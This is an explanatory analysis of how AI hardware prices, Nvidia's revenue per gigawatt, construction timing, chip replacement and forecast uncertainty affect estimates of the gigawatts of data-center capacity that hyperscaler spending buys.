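Suppose a new chip is twice as fast as the old one, draws the same power and costs 1.3 times as much. Performance per watt doubles and performance per dollar rises 54% (2 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.54), so the price per watt rises 30%. A buyer with a fixed hardware budget gets 54% more computing speed but 23% fewer gigawatts.

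### Fixed computing speed, budget or power

The effect of better chips on electricity demand depends on what the buyer holds constant. Suppose that a plan based on the old chip calls for 10 GW, $300 billion of hardware and 10 million H100-equivalents. Switching to the new chip changes the plan as follows:

| What the buyer holds constant | Power | Hardware cost | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
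| (Original plan, old chip) | 10 GW | $300 billion | 10 million |
| Computing speed | 5 GW | $195 billion | 10 million |
| Budget | 7.7 GW | $300 billion | 15.4 million |
| Power | 10 GW | $390 billion | 20 million |

An AI developer that needs a fixed amount of computing, for example to train a model of a certain size, can halve its power use with chips that are twice as efficient. Predictions that efficient chips will relieve the grid usually assume that developers' needs are fixed in this way. This is uncommon at the moment because companies short of computing power have little reason to stop at a fixed amount.

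Hyperscalers set yearly budgets, so the price per watt determines how many gigawatts they can buy. If the new chip cost the same per watt as the old one, the budget would still buy 10 GW, even though the chip did twice as much computing per watt.

A developer with a signed power contract will normally try to use all the contracted power, so when the cost per gigawatt changes, the budget changes and the number of gigawatts stays the same. A plan that fixes both, like Stargate's $500 billion for 10 GW, works only at one price, in this case $50 billion per gigawatt. If the cost rose to $60 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI and its partners would have to find another $100 billion or settle for 8.3 GW.

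### Cost drift at the measured rates

Published growth rates give a cost drift anywhere from a fall of 9% a year to a rise of 8%.

| Hardware | Growth per watt | Growth per dollar | Cost drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators, 2010–2023 | 26% | 39% | −9% |
| General GPUs, same 2023 study | 29% | 32% | −2% |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Best chips (per watt), average purchases since 2023 (per dollar) | 40% | 49% | −6% |
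| The same, without adjusting for inflation | 40% | 45% | −3% |
| Best chips (per watt), leading chips in Epoch AI's database (per dollar) | 40% | 30% | +8% |

The rates for general GPUs come from doubling times of 2.7 years for performance per watt and 2.5 years for performance per dollar, which Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reproduces from Epoch AI's 2023 study. The supercomputer row follows from the finding that power and hardware cost both doubled each year, so the cost per watt did not change.

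The last three rows are weaker evidence because they pair Rahman's rate with price trends for other groups of chips. The accelerator row has the best-matched data, but combining the extremes of its two confidence intervals gives a range from a 20% yearly fall to a 2% yearly rise.

A single change of generation can be checked directly. Between the H100 and the GB200, performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.46 and performance per dollar by a factor of 1.76:

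1.46 ÷ 1.76 = 0.83

The price therefore fell by 17%, from $37 per watt to about $31. These figures count only the GPUs and their rated power, and most of the fall disappears once the power used by the rest of the server is included. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives a maximum of 10.2 kW for a server with eight Nvidia H200s, which belong to the same generation as the H100. That is 1,275 watts per GPU, compared with about 1,830 in a GB200 rack. At those levels, an H100 costs $20.40 per watt of server power and a GB200 costs $20.20.

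The newer rack uses a larger share of its power for GPUs, its most expensive parts. Chip trends alone therefore overstate how fast hardware is getting cheaper per watt.

### Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt

Jensen Huang has twice estimated how much Nvidia earns from each gigawatt of new data centers. In November 2025, he put it at $20 billion to $25 billion for Hopper (the H100's generation), about $30 billion for Blackwell, and more for Rubin, according to Rev's transcript, *NVIDIA Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2025). In August 2026, he estimated $18 billion for Hopper, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Rubin, according to NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

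Nvidia's estimates for the two older generations dropped between the two calls, although the hardware was the same. Nvidia may have switched from counting IT capacity to counting facility capacity. If facility capacity is 1.2 times IT capacity, that switch would lower an estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt to $25 billion. Nvidia has not said which capacity it meant on either call.

Both sets of figures rise with each generation. Hopper sales began in 2022 and Rubin shipments in August 2026, so the rise from $18 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt took about four years, or 22% a year. At Huang's figures, filling the 4.25 GW first phase of SB Energy's Ohio campus would bring Nvidia $106 billion with Blackwell systems and $170 billion with Rubin systems, though the site's power supply is the same.

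Huang's estimates for a complete data center have risen more slowly. In the August call, he said a gigawatt cost about $30 billion five years ago and $60 billion now, which is growth of 15% a year. El Financiero's *¿Cuánto cuesta construir una ‘fábrica de IA’?* (2026) quotes him as saying in June that the cost started at $20 billion to $30 billion, was then $50 billion to $60 billion, and would "soon" be $80 billion to $100 billion. His estimate of the current cost varies, as he also mentioned "$50 billion data centers" in the August call and used $50 billion again in October. Growth from $30 billion to $50 billion would be about 11% a year.

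Huang benefits from quoting large numbers because they suggest large future sales, but other estimates show a similar rise. Van Nieuwerburgh's campus costs $41 billion per gigawatt with GB300 racks and $50 billion with Rubin racks at Foxconn's price. The GB300 went on sale in the second quarter of 2025, a little over a year before Rubin, so the increase is about 17% a year. This may overstate the trend because it relies on a single, unusually high price for the Rubin rack.

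### Why gigawatts cost more than the chip trends suggest

Part of the increase in Nvidia's revenue comes from selling more of what goes into a data center. The $40 billion for Rubin includes ordinary processors, several kinds of networking, and accelerators from Groq, a chip company that partnered with Nvidia in 2025. Foxconn's Rubin racks come to $32.4 billion per gigawatt, so at least $7.6 billion of Nvidia's figure must cover other products.

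When a customer starts buying its network switches from Nvidia instead of another company, Nvidia's revenue rises but the data center doesn't become more expensive. Huang told analysts that the "vast majority" of data centers would use Rubin racks without Groq hardware, so $40 billion is closer to a maximum than an average.

Better cooling and power management also raise the cost of a gigawatt of facility capacity, because they leave more of the power for computing equipment. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* gives a PUE of 1.25 for Blackwell systems and 1.1 for Rubin. If the ratio of facility capacity to IT capacity fell by the same proportion, each gigawatt of facility capacity would hold 14% more computing equipment and cost correspondingly more to fill. Peak ratios probably improve less than yearly averages such as PUE, so 14%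 is an upper limit.

Nvidia also offers software that runs chips below their maximum power, which it says lets a 500 MW site hold up to 30% more GPUs. Each chip does somewhat less work but uses much less power, so performance per watt rises while performance per dollar falls slightly. The owner may spend up to 30% more on GPUs for the same site.

Memory has also become more expensive. Nvidia said in August that memory prices had risen more than it expected and would rise further in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to buy up to $160 billion of memory during a single quarter. By late October, its commitments to all suppliers had reached $390 billion, more than three times the total six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates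 $20 billion* (2026).

Nvidia has so far absorbed much of the increase because it is honoring the prices in existing orders. Its gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of the products, was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October, and it expects 71% to 72% in the next one. New prices take effect in the fiscal quarter that begins around February 2027, and Nvidia expects them to raise the margin to 72% to 73%.

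Nvidia's margins give a rough idea of how much its prices might rise. At a 75% margin, its costs are 25 cents per dollar of sales. At 71.5%, they are 28.5 cents, or 14% more. If costs stopped rising, Nvidia would need to raise prices by about 4% to bring its margin to 72.5%, which would add $1.4 billion to its $40 billion per gigawatt. Returning to 75% would take a 14% increase, or $5.6 billion. These figures assume that higher costs caused the whole drop in margin. Early production of Rubin may have caused some of it, in which case prices would be under less pressure to rise.

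The rest of the site is also getting more expensive. Construction costs per megawatt rose 21% between late 2024 and 2026, or at least 10% a year. If the $26 billion of IT hardware in Epoch AI's price per gigawatt got 6% cheaper in a year while the other $12 billion rose 10%, the total would fall by only 1%:

$26 billion × 0.94 + $12 billion × 1.10 = $37.6 billion

If hardware costs instead rose 8%, the total would be $41.3 billion, an increase of 9%. The percentage change in cost is therefore likely to be higher for a whole site than for its chips, at least until construction prices settle.

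### Whether sellers can charge for efficiency

Nvidia's explanation for its rising revenue per gigawatt is that efficient chips are worth more to customers who can't get more power. As an argument about prices, it has four steps:

1. The buyer has a fixed supply of power.
2. A more efficient chip produces more output from that power, and the buyer can sell the extra output.
3. The buyer will therefore pay more per watt for the more efficient chip.
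4. The seller can keep part of the gain, because the buyer has no equally good alternative.

If all four hold, the price per watt will rise along with performance per watt, so performance per dollar will improve more slowly than performance per watt.

Nvidia has argued for the first two steps for some time. NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) links better energy efficiency to revenue on the grounds that "data centers are power limited". But other inputs are also in short supply. When an analyst asked Huang in August 2026 to rank the constraints on growth, including power, buildings, memory and chip manufacturing, he said the entire supply chain was struggling. Nvidia expects its own supply to fall short of demand until at least January 2028.

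A company that has power but can't get enough chips wants the most output per chip and values power efficiency less. Chip prices may still rise because chips are scarce, so higher prices alone are weak evidence that buyers are paying for efficiency.

Revenue and profit don't rise in proportion to output. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket* reports that SemiAnalysis estimates a gigawatt of Rubin racks earns about 39% more revenue and 42% more profit than the best GB300 setup. Both gains are far smaller than the output gain of up to 30 times that Nvidia advertises, partly because owners of older chips can sell slower responses.

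Whether 39% more revenue justifies Rubin's price depends on how much a gigawatt earns to begin with. By Huang's figures, Nvidia receives $15 billion more per gigawatt for Rubin than for Blackwell. With Epoch AI's capital recovery factor of 0.24 for IT hardware, the buyer must earn another $3.6 billion a year to cover the difference.

Huang puts the revenue of a 1 GW site at about $40 billion a year, according to Asianet Newsable. A 39% increase would add $15.6 billion, more than four times what the buyer needs. In *Adding It Up*, Collins (2026) compared the $40 billion with data center companies' disclosed contracts and found that it matches deals lasting three to six months. Contracts of five years or more pay roughly $10 billion to $20 billion a year per gigawatt.

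| Revenue per GW per year | 39% increase | Added cost of Rubin per year |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion (short contracts) | $15.6 billion | $3.6 billion |
| $20 billion (best long contracts) | $7.8 billion | $3.6 billion |
| $10 billion (cheapest long contracts) | $3.9 billion | $3.6 billion |

Rubin barely pays for itself on the cheapest long contracts, assuming that those contracts are for Blackwell-era capacity and that their prices would rise as much as SemiAnalysis expects revenue to. This suggests that Nvidia could charge much more only while computing power is scarce enough to keep short-contract prices high.

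The evidence is mixed on the last step, that the seller can keep part of the gain. If Nvidia were capturing a growing share of the value of efficiency, its gross margin should be rising. It was 73.6% in the quarter that ended in October 2025 and 75% in the quarter that ended in July 2026, and it is expected to fall. Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt seems to be rising mainly because each gigawatt contains more expensive hardware, sold at a similar percentage markup. Its gross profit still grows as a result, from about $19 billion per gigawatt of Blackwell to about $29 billion per gigawatt of Rubin at a 72% margin.

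Competition could reduce that profit, since several large customers design their own chips. On the November earnings call, an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share against custom chips. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer and then interim chief executive, largely avoided the question. Amazon has one of the best alternatives, its own Trainium chips, but it is still paying Nvidia's prices and agreed in August to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028.

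Huang expects the trend to continue. Asked whether Nvidia's revenue could reach $60 billion or $80 billion per gigawatt, he said the figure would be higher after Rubin and that the ideal amount of computing in a gigawatt was infinite. Customers would agree only if the extra hardware kept earning more than it cost.

### Nvidia, custom and Huawei chips

Since a site's power supply doesn't determine which chips go into it, the cost per gigawatt also varies between chipmakers. The table shows the price of complete systems divided by their power, using figures from ChinaTalk and estimates for Blackwell and Rubin racks.

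| System | Price | Power | Dollars per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 server (8 GPUs) | $450,000 | 10.2 kW | $44 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack | $2.6–3.0 million | 132–145 kW | $18–23 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack | $4 million | 142 kW | $28 |
| Nvidia Rubin rack | $5.0–9.1 million | 216 kW | $23–42 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix384 | $8 million | 600 kW | $13 |

The low end of the Rubin range comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*, which gives an estimated price of $5 million to $7.8 million per rack. At $5 million, Rubin would be cheaper per watt than the GB300, which is unlikely because Morgan Stanley estimates that the parts alone cost around $8 million. At $8 million, a Rubin rack costs $37 per watt, about 30% more than a GB300 rack.

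The H200 server looks expensive because ChinaTalk uses the price of a complete server from Nvidia, which it puts at $322,500 to $500,000. Hyperscalers usually build their own servers, and eight H100s at Epoch AI's estimated price would cost $208,000.

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 is the cheapest per watt and also the least efficient. According to ChinaTalk, it has nearly twice the peak speed of a GB200 rack, but uses about four times the power and costs about three times as much. Its price per watt is therefore roughly three-quarters that of the GB200, but its performance is only about half as high per watt and two-thirds as high per dollar.

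ChinaTalk also estimates what a 400 MW data center would cost with each system, using construction costs of $6 million per megawatt in China and $10 million in the United States. The speeds are those it calculates the systems can reach in training, given their limited memory bandwidth.

| 400 MW site | Hardware | Construction | Total per GW | Training speed (US site = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
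| United States, GB200 | $5.6 billion | $4.0 billion | $24 billion | 100 |
| China, Huawei | $4.2 billion | $2.4 billion | $16 billion | 52 |
| China, H200 | $13.8 billion | $2.4 billion | $41 billion | 91 |

These totals are rougher than the estimates for 2026. The American one is low partly because ChinaTalk uses a low rack price, leaves out networking between the GB200 racks, and assumes that the facility needs only 11% more power than its computers. But the two Chinese sites differ in cost by a factor of 2.5 despite having the same power supply, so converting Chinese spending into gigawatts requires knowing which chips the money buys. The supply of memory chips may also limit Chinese capacity more than money does, because Huawei depends on a shrinking stockpile of foreign ones and could not fill many such sites.

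For custom chips, Epoch AI has prices but the comparison lacks a matching set of power ratings. If the performance per watt of Google's TPU v6e were as good as the GB200's, its 5.9-fold lead over the H100 in performance per dollar would put its price per watt at only a quarter of the H100's:

1.46 ÷ 5.9 = 0.25

That would be about $9 per watt, compared with $31 for the GB200. A large gap is plausible, since Google doesn't pay Nvidia's margin.

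The saving for a whole site is much smaller. According to Euro2day's *Berstein*, a Greek report on Bernstein's 2025 analysis, GPUs account for 39% of the cost of an Nvidia-based site, and Nvidia's gross profit alone for about 29%. Bernstein expects custom chips to save only 19% because it assumes their suppliers earn margins of about 50%, against about 70% for Nvidia. A company that moved half of its new capacity from Nvidia to custom chips would cut its average cost per gigawatt by nearly 10%.

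Switching from Nvidia's chips to custom chips would reduce a company's cost per gigawatt only once. After that, the cost would again follow the prices of chips, memory and construction. A rise in memory prices could raise the price of custom chips more than Nvidia's, because buyers of custom chips pay closer to production cost, with no large seller's margin to absorb the increase.

Euro2day reports that Broadcom and AMD have cited much lower figures of $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, which Bernstein considered less realistic than its own $35 billion. Broadcom and AMD were probably counting only the products they would sell, in which case the right comparison is Nvidia's $25 billion of revenue per gigawatt of Blackwell.

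## Delays, unfinished sites and replacement chips

A company buys land and power equipment, then puts up the building, then buys the chips, all before the site starts working. While spending grows, each year's budget includes payments for the bigger sites of later years, so dividing it by the cost per gigawatt overstates the capacity that opens that year. The timing factor corrects for this. Some of the budget also pays for replacement chips, which lowers the new-capacity share.

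### Calculating the timing factor

Suppose spending grows 35% a year, about half the rate the International Energy Agency expects for five large technology companies in 2026, and the cost per gigawatt holds steady. Computing equipment makes up 70% of the cost, and owners pay for it three months before switch-on. The site makes up the other 30%, and owners pay for it an average of a year before switch-on.

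This year's equipment payments go to capacity that opens three months later, when openings are 1.35^0.25 = 1.08 times as large. This year's site payments go to capacity that opens a year later, when openings are 1.35 times as large. Compared with the cost of the capacity that opens this year, spending is therefore:

0.7 × 1.35^0.25 + 0.3 × 1.35 = 1.16

timing factor = 1 ÷ 1.16 = 0.86

A budget that will eventually pay for 10 GW would coincide with 8.6 GW of openings. The factor depends on both the growth rate and how early owners pay for the site:

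| Growth in spending | Site paid one year ahead | Site paid two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| −20% | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35% | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.58 |

If spending is flat, the factor is 1 however long construction takes, because this year's spending on future sites equals earlier spending on this year's sites.

The three-month lead for chips matches the lag Epoch AI assumes between a chip's sale and its deployment, but it may be too long for the newest systems. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia says hyperscalers put their Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation. With a one-month lead, the factor at 35% growth would be 0.89.

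### How long sites take to build

A one-year average lead for the site would fit a two-year project with evenly spread payments. Among the large US sites that Epoch AI tracked in November 2025, though, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility capacity ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Some of these times were projections, including the shortest, the 12 months that Elon Musk's company xAI expected to need for its Colossus 2 site.

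Epoch AI dates the start of construction from permits or satellite images of land clearing. When it can't directly see that a site is operating, it assumes operation begins 150 days after the roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network.

Bigger projects can take longer. In 2025, Epoch AI put the lead time for Meta's Hyperion campus at four to five years, compared with two years for the 1.2 GW at Abilene. But large campuses open one building at a time, so early spending adds capacity long before the last building is ready.

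Waiting for electricity often takes longer than construction. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor reports that building the shell takes 18 to 24 months in most US markets. It puts the average wait for grid power at four years, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. The four-year figure comes from the property firm JLL and is measured from a developer's first request to the utility. UA.News' *US data center construction costs rose 13% in 2026* cites a Turner & Townsend survey of 400 industry professionals, in which more than half said a connection typically takes one to two years and nearly a third said more than two.

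These waits affect the timing factor less than their length suggests, because a developer can file a request years before spending much, and only the time between payment and switch-on counts. Waiting is expensive when a building is finished but has no power. Moody's warns lenders in *Power without delivery* that the gap between completing a building and having a working data center may be a growing risk. If the chips have already arrived, that gap delays the whole investment, not only the 30% spent on the site.

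Analysts disagree about whether construction is getting faster. SynMax, which monitors sites by satellite, covers 138 US projects due in 2025 in *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) and finds that the median build was five months shorter than before. Meta installed GPU clusters in large tents while the permanent buildings were still going up, although its average project was slower than the industry's. Morgan Stanley's analysts, however, said in July 2026 that the time from groundbreaking to switch-on had lengthened to as much as three years, and gave this as one reason companies are spending earlier (reported by 莊 in *大摩看好AI軍備競賽！五大雲端巨頭2028年資本支出衝1.4兆美元、「這家公司」仍是首選*). Both could be right, because SynMax's median leaves out extreme delays and three years is Morgan Stanley's upper end.

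Announced opening dates are unreliable. Satellite data that SynMax gave the *Financial Times* in April 2026 suggested that almost 40% of the US projects due that year could be at least three months late, according to in.gr's *Οι καθυστερήσεις στα data centers μπλοκάρουν την επέκταση της AI* (2026). At the Stargate site in Shackelford County, the developer had cleared land for six buildings, but only one showed signs of construction.

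*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports a similar estimate from the energy research firm Currence, which expects 30% to 50% of the large-scale capacity due in 2026 to be late. The share may be higher, because developers had scheduled about 16 GW for the year but only about 5 GW was under construction by July, and a typical build takes 12 to 18 months.

Epoch AI's own forecasts have also been too optimistic. In November 2025, it expected five US sites to pass 1 GW of facility capacity by July 2026. A year later, the fifth-largest operating site in its database had 473 MW of IT capacity, or about 0.66 GW of facility capacity if peak facility power is 1.4 times IT power, so at least one of the five was late.

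Delays cut the most capacity in the year they begin, because there are no late sites from the previous year to offset them. If 40% of projects slipped by three months, and openings were growing 35% a year, about 11% of the year's new capacity would move into the next year. That would lower the timing factor from 0.86 to about 0.77.

### How much each company pays in advance

According to 2026 Morgan Stanley estimates reported by the Croatian technology magazine Bug, at least half of the 2026 capex of Amazon, Microsoft and Meta will produce capacity only in 2027 or later, because they are buying power equipment, land and memory early. For Google, the share is about 10%. At the midpoints of the four companies' guidance, at least $285 billion of their combined $730 billion in 2026 capex would go to capacity that opens after 2026.

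It would be a mistake to cut the capacity estimate for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta in half, because some of what opens in 2026 was already paid for in 2025. If the companies had also paid for half of their 2025 budgets in advance, and spending grew 35%, the factor would be:

0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 1.35 = 0.87

That is almost the same as the 0.86 in the steady-growth example, where 53% of each year's spending goes to capacity that opens in a later year. The same calculation gives 0.97 for Google and about 0.90 for the four companies together.

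The factor would be lower if the companies had only recently begun to pay so far ahead. If the advance share was 40% in 2025 and rose to 50% in 2026, the factor for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be about 0.80. It would also be lower if much of the money went to sites that open in 2028 or later.

Company accounts offer a partial check because they list assets that a company has paid for but not yet put into service. GlobeSt (2025) reports that at the end of 2024 Alphabet had $50.6 billion of these assets, up 44% in a year, and Amazon had $46.4 billion, up 62%. Together, the two companies spent about $33 billion more on such assets in 2024 than they put into service.

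Alphabet's balance was larger than Amazon's, which is hard to reconcile with Morgan Stanley's view that Google pays for very little in advance. The accounts don't disprove that estimate, because they are two years older and include offices and warehouses, but they are a reason to be cautious about giving Google a factor close to 1.

Leases have the opposite effect on timing. When a landlord builds the site, the tenant records a finance lease only when the lease begins, which is about when the building is ready. If a company leased all its buildings this way and bought its own chips, its timing factor at 35% growth would be about 0.95. The landlord would still spend the money before the building was ready, so an estimate of worldwide capacity that adds up the owners' capex needs the lower factor.

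Spending and capacity also moved together when Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October, because late GPU rentals pushed both into 2027. Mint reports that Microsoft expects its capex to accelerate in the first half of that year as the capacity arrives. At $41 billion per gigawatt, $5 billion corresponds to about 0.12 GW. The guidance already includes the cut, so a forecaster who also lowered the timing factor for this delay would count it twice.

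The mix of purchases is a clue to what will open soon. Microsoft spent about 75% of its capex in the quarter that ended in September 2026 on short-lived assets such as GPUs and CPUs, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*. The share had been about 66% in the previous three quarters and 50% a year earlier. A company that moves its spending from buildings to chips is usually filling sites it paid for earlier, so its timing factor should rise. However, part of Microsoft's increase may come from its July accounting change, which keeps more building leases out of capex.

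For 2026, a timing factor of 0.75 to 0.9 fits most of this evidence. The upper end applies if growth is moderate and delays are few, and the lower end if growth is faster or delays are widespread.

### Replacement spending

When a company puts new chips into an old building, the site's computing performance can rise greatly while its power supply stays the same. If performance per watt improves 26% to 40% a year, the replacements for five-year-old chips do three to five times as much work per watt. The site might gain a little IT capacity if the owner also installs more efficient cooling, but its capacity in gigawatts barely changes.

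Replacement could eventually become very expensive. Suppose that the industry has 40 GW of IT capacity, that chips last five years, and that servers and networking cost $36 billion per gigawatt, as in BofA's estimate. Owners would then have to replace a fifth of the equipment each year:

40 GW ÷ 5 × $36 billion = $288 billion a year

They would have to spend this before adding any capacity. For comparison, Morgan Stanley estimates that five large companies had about 30 GW of computing capacity in 2025, according to 莊.

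The $288 billion estimate applies only if the 40 GW contains equal amounts of equipment of every age. In a fast-growing industry, most equipment is new, and owners replace only the few gigawatts they installed five years ago. If yearly additions had grown 35% a year, about 3 GW would be due for replacement now, at a cost of $107 billion.

| Chip life | Yearly replacement, equal ages | Replacement now, after 35% yearly growth |
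|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $480 billion | $256 billion |
| 5 years | $288 billion | $107 billion |
| 6 years | $240 billion | $74 billion |
| 10 years | $144 billion | $20 billion |

Replacement therefore takes a small share of spending during a boom and a much larger one afterward. If growth slowed, a company could keep its capex steady for years while adding fewer and fewer gigawatts. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* argues that if demand for computing rises permanently, investment will stay high because owners have to keep replacing the equipment.

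Replacement spending in 2026 is probably below $107 billion, because AI chips were only a small part of what companies bought in 2021. AI accounts for 70% to 80% of the hyperscalers' capital spending, and subtracting a few percentage points for replacements leaves roughly 65% to 75% for new capacity in 2026. The deduction will have to grow as the much larger purchases made from 2023 onward need replacing.

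### How long chips last

Estimates of a chip's useful life range from about three to ten years, partly because they differ on what ends it. A chip can break, it can become less profitable than a new one in the same space, or its owner can finish writing off its cost. Alphabet spreads the cost of its servers and networking equipment over six years, according to Fitzgerald, but it may replace them sooner or later.

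*DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of whether second-hand GPUs can still run language models, says that data centers retire many GPUs after about three years to make room for new products. Its evidence is the price of used chips on eBay. By March 2026, an Nvidia A100 from 2020 sold for $1,900, 84% below its original price, and a V100 from 2018 sold for $60, a fall of more than 99%. These prices show how little buyers will pay for old chips, but not when data centers stop using them.

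The chips can physically last much longer. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the GPUs in Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, are busy 85% to 94% of the time for five to six years, then do lighter work for several more. The study spreads their manufacturing emissions over ten years. A public research center may keep old machines longer than a company would, since it doesn't lose sales by running slower chips.

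In commercial data centers, the best evidence that chips stay in use longer is still the high rental prices that Lee and Greenbaum pointed to, and newer figures are stronger. According to Observer, Nvidia said in November 2026 that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Rental rates for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, had risen more than 60% since its introduction. Owners have little reason to scrap four-year-old chips that earn more than they did when new.

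But "up to twice" is a maximum, and Nvidia benefits when customers believe that its chips hold their value. The shortage behind the high rates may also end. Tomasz Tunguz, an investor at Theory Ventures, told Observer that "nobody knows how long that pricing power is sustained". The rental and resale figures don't conflict much, because they are for chips of different ages. Hopper went on sale in 2022, while the A100 was almost six years old when its price had fallen 84%, and the V100 was almost eight.

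Running costs are too low to make owners retire old chips. At Epoch AI's electricity price, an H100 and its share of the server and cooling use less than $1,000 of electricity a year, while Anthropic's rent for Colossus 1 works out to about $68,000 a year per GPU. At anything close to that rent, an owner would switch off a working chip only to free up its power and space for a better one.

An owner who replaces working Blackwell racks with Rubin has to cover the full cost of the new racks, not just the price difference between the two generations. At $36 billion per gigawatt, the annual cost is about $8.6 billion. The swap would be worthwhile at short-contract prices, where Rubin adds $15.6 billion of yearly revenue per gigawatt, but not on long contracts, where it adds at most about $7.8 billion. A company with spare power would do better to install the new racks beside the old ones.

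Chip lives of five or six years therefore look more likely than three while computing capacity is scarce, though a severe shortage of electricity could shorten them. If demand fell, old chips would earn less, so owners might retire them earlier, but they would also have less reason to buy replacements. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in July 2026 that if demand changed, the company could slow its purchases of servers, its largest cost, and stagger the chips it planned to install, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Soars After Results*. Some buildings could then have power connections but few computers.

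## How uncertainty in the inputs carries into the gigawatt estimate

Each input to the conversion has a range of plausible values. The timing factor for 2026 is probably between 0.75 and 0.9, and a gigawatt of facility capacity costs about $30 billion to $50 billion, depending mostly on its chips. Combining the most favorable values gives a high estimate, and combining the least favorable ones gives a low estimate. A realistic range is narrower, because the four inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction and their errors will probably partly cancel.

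### Why errors add on a logarithmic scale

Suppose a forecaster sets spending 10% too high and the cost per gigawatt 10% too low. Both mistakes raise the estimate, which comes out 22% too high:

1.10 ÷ 0.90 = 1.22

The errors multiply because the formula multiplies and divides its inputs. Logarithms make the errors easier to combine by turning multiplication into addition and division into subtraction. For example, if the numerator is 10% too high and the denominator is 10% too low, the logarithm of the combined error is ln 1.10 − ln 0.90 = 0.095 − (−0.105) = 0.20. This is the logarithm of 1.22, so the estimate is about 22% too high.

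The whole formula becomes a sum:

ln(gigawatts added) = ln(spending) + ln(new-capacity share) + ln(timing factor) − ln(cost per gigawatt)

An error of 0.10 in any of these logarithms changes the logarithm of the gigawatt estimate by 0.10. Small errors on this scale are close to percentage errors, so 0.10 is about 10%. For large errors, the logarithmic scale is more sensible than percentages. An estimate that is twice the true value is 100% too high and one that is half the true value is 50% too low, but both are wrong by a factor of two, or 0.69 on the logarithmic scale.

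Standard deviation is the usual measure of how large an error is likely to be. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) on the logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of them are smaller than one standard deviation, and 90% are smaller than 1.645. An input with a log standard deviation of 0.20 therefore has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 1.39 of its central value, since e^(1.645 × 0.20) = 1.39.

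### The variance formula

Standard deviations do not simply add up. When two errors are independent, one will often be high while the other is low. What adds up is the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Two independent errors of 0.20 combine to 0.28, not 0.40:

√(0.20² + 0.20²) = 0.28

If the errors are correlated, the sum must also include their covariance, which is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. A correlation of 1 means the errors always move together, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means they always move in opposite directions.

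With S for spending, N for the new-capacity share, T for the timing factor and C for the cost per gigawatt, and σ for each one's log standard deviation, the formula is:

variance of ln(gigawatts) = σS² + σN² + σT² + σC² + 2cov(S,N) + 2cov(S,T) + 2cov(N,T) − 2cov(S,C) − 2cov(N,C) − 2cov(T,C)

The covariances that involve cost have a minus sign because the formula divides by cost. If the estimates of spending and cost are both too high, the two errors offset each other.

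### Four hyperscalers in 2027

BofA estimates that hyperscalers' capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, according to the Italian news site LaC News24. That is about 35% more than the $860 billion the bank expected Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft to spend in 2026. A new-capacity share of 0.75 is at the top of the range that fits 2026, and assumes that AI's share keeps rising. The timing factor of 0.86 matches 35% growth in spending, and $50 billion is roughly the cost of a gigawatt of facility capacity with Nvidia's Rubin chips. The central estimate is:

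$1,163 billion × 0.75 × 0.86 ÷ $50 billion per GW = 15 GW

The standard deviations in the table are assumptions that illustrate the method, not measurements.

| Input | Central value | Assumed log standard deviation | Implied 90% range | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $1,163 billion | 0.12 | $955–1,417 billion | 12% |
| New-capacity share | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.59–0.96 | 19% |
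| Timing factor | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.62–1.20 | 34% |
| Cost per gigawatt | $50 billion | 0.20 | $36–69 billion | 34% |

If the errors are independent, the variances add up to 0.117:

√(0.0144 + 0.0225 + 0.0400 + 0.0400) = 0.34

A standard deviation of 0.34 puts the 90% range within a factor of 1.75 of the median, or 8.5 to 26 GW.

Timing and cost each account for about a third of the variance, so better information about either would help more than a better spending forecast. Halving the standard deviation of the timing factor would narrow the range to about 9 to 24 GW, while doing the same for spending would barely change the range.

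That ranking depends on the assumed standard deviation of 0.12 for spending, which looks too small. Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026) reports that analysts' average forecast of 2026 capex for five hyperscalers rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. That is a change of 0.41 on the logarithmic scale, more than three times the assumed standard deviation. According to TradingPedia's *AI Infrastructure Drives Hyperscaler Spending* (2026), the bank Citi raised its 2027 estimates for Alphabet, Meta and Amazon by 12% to 22% in a single update in July, lifting their combined total by about 18%. If the standard deviation for spending were 0.25, the total standard deviation would be 0.41 and the range would be 7.7 to 29 GW.

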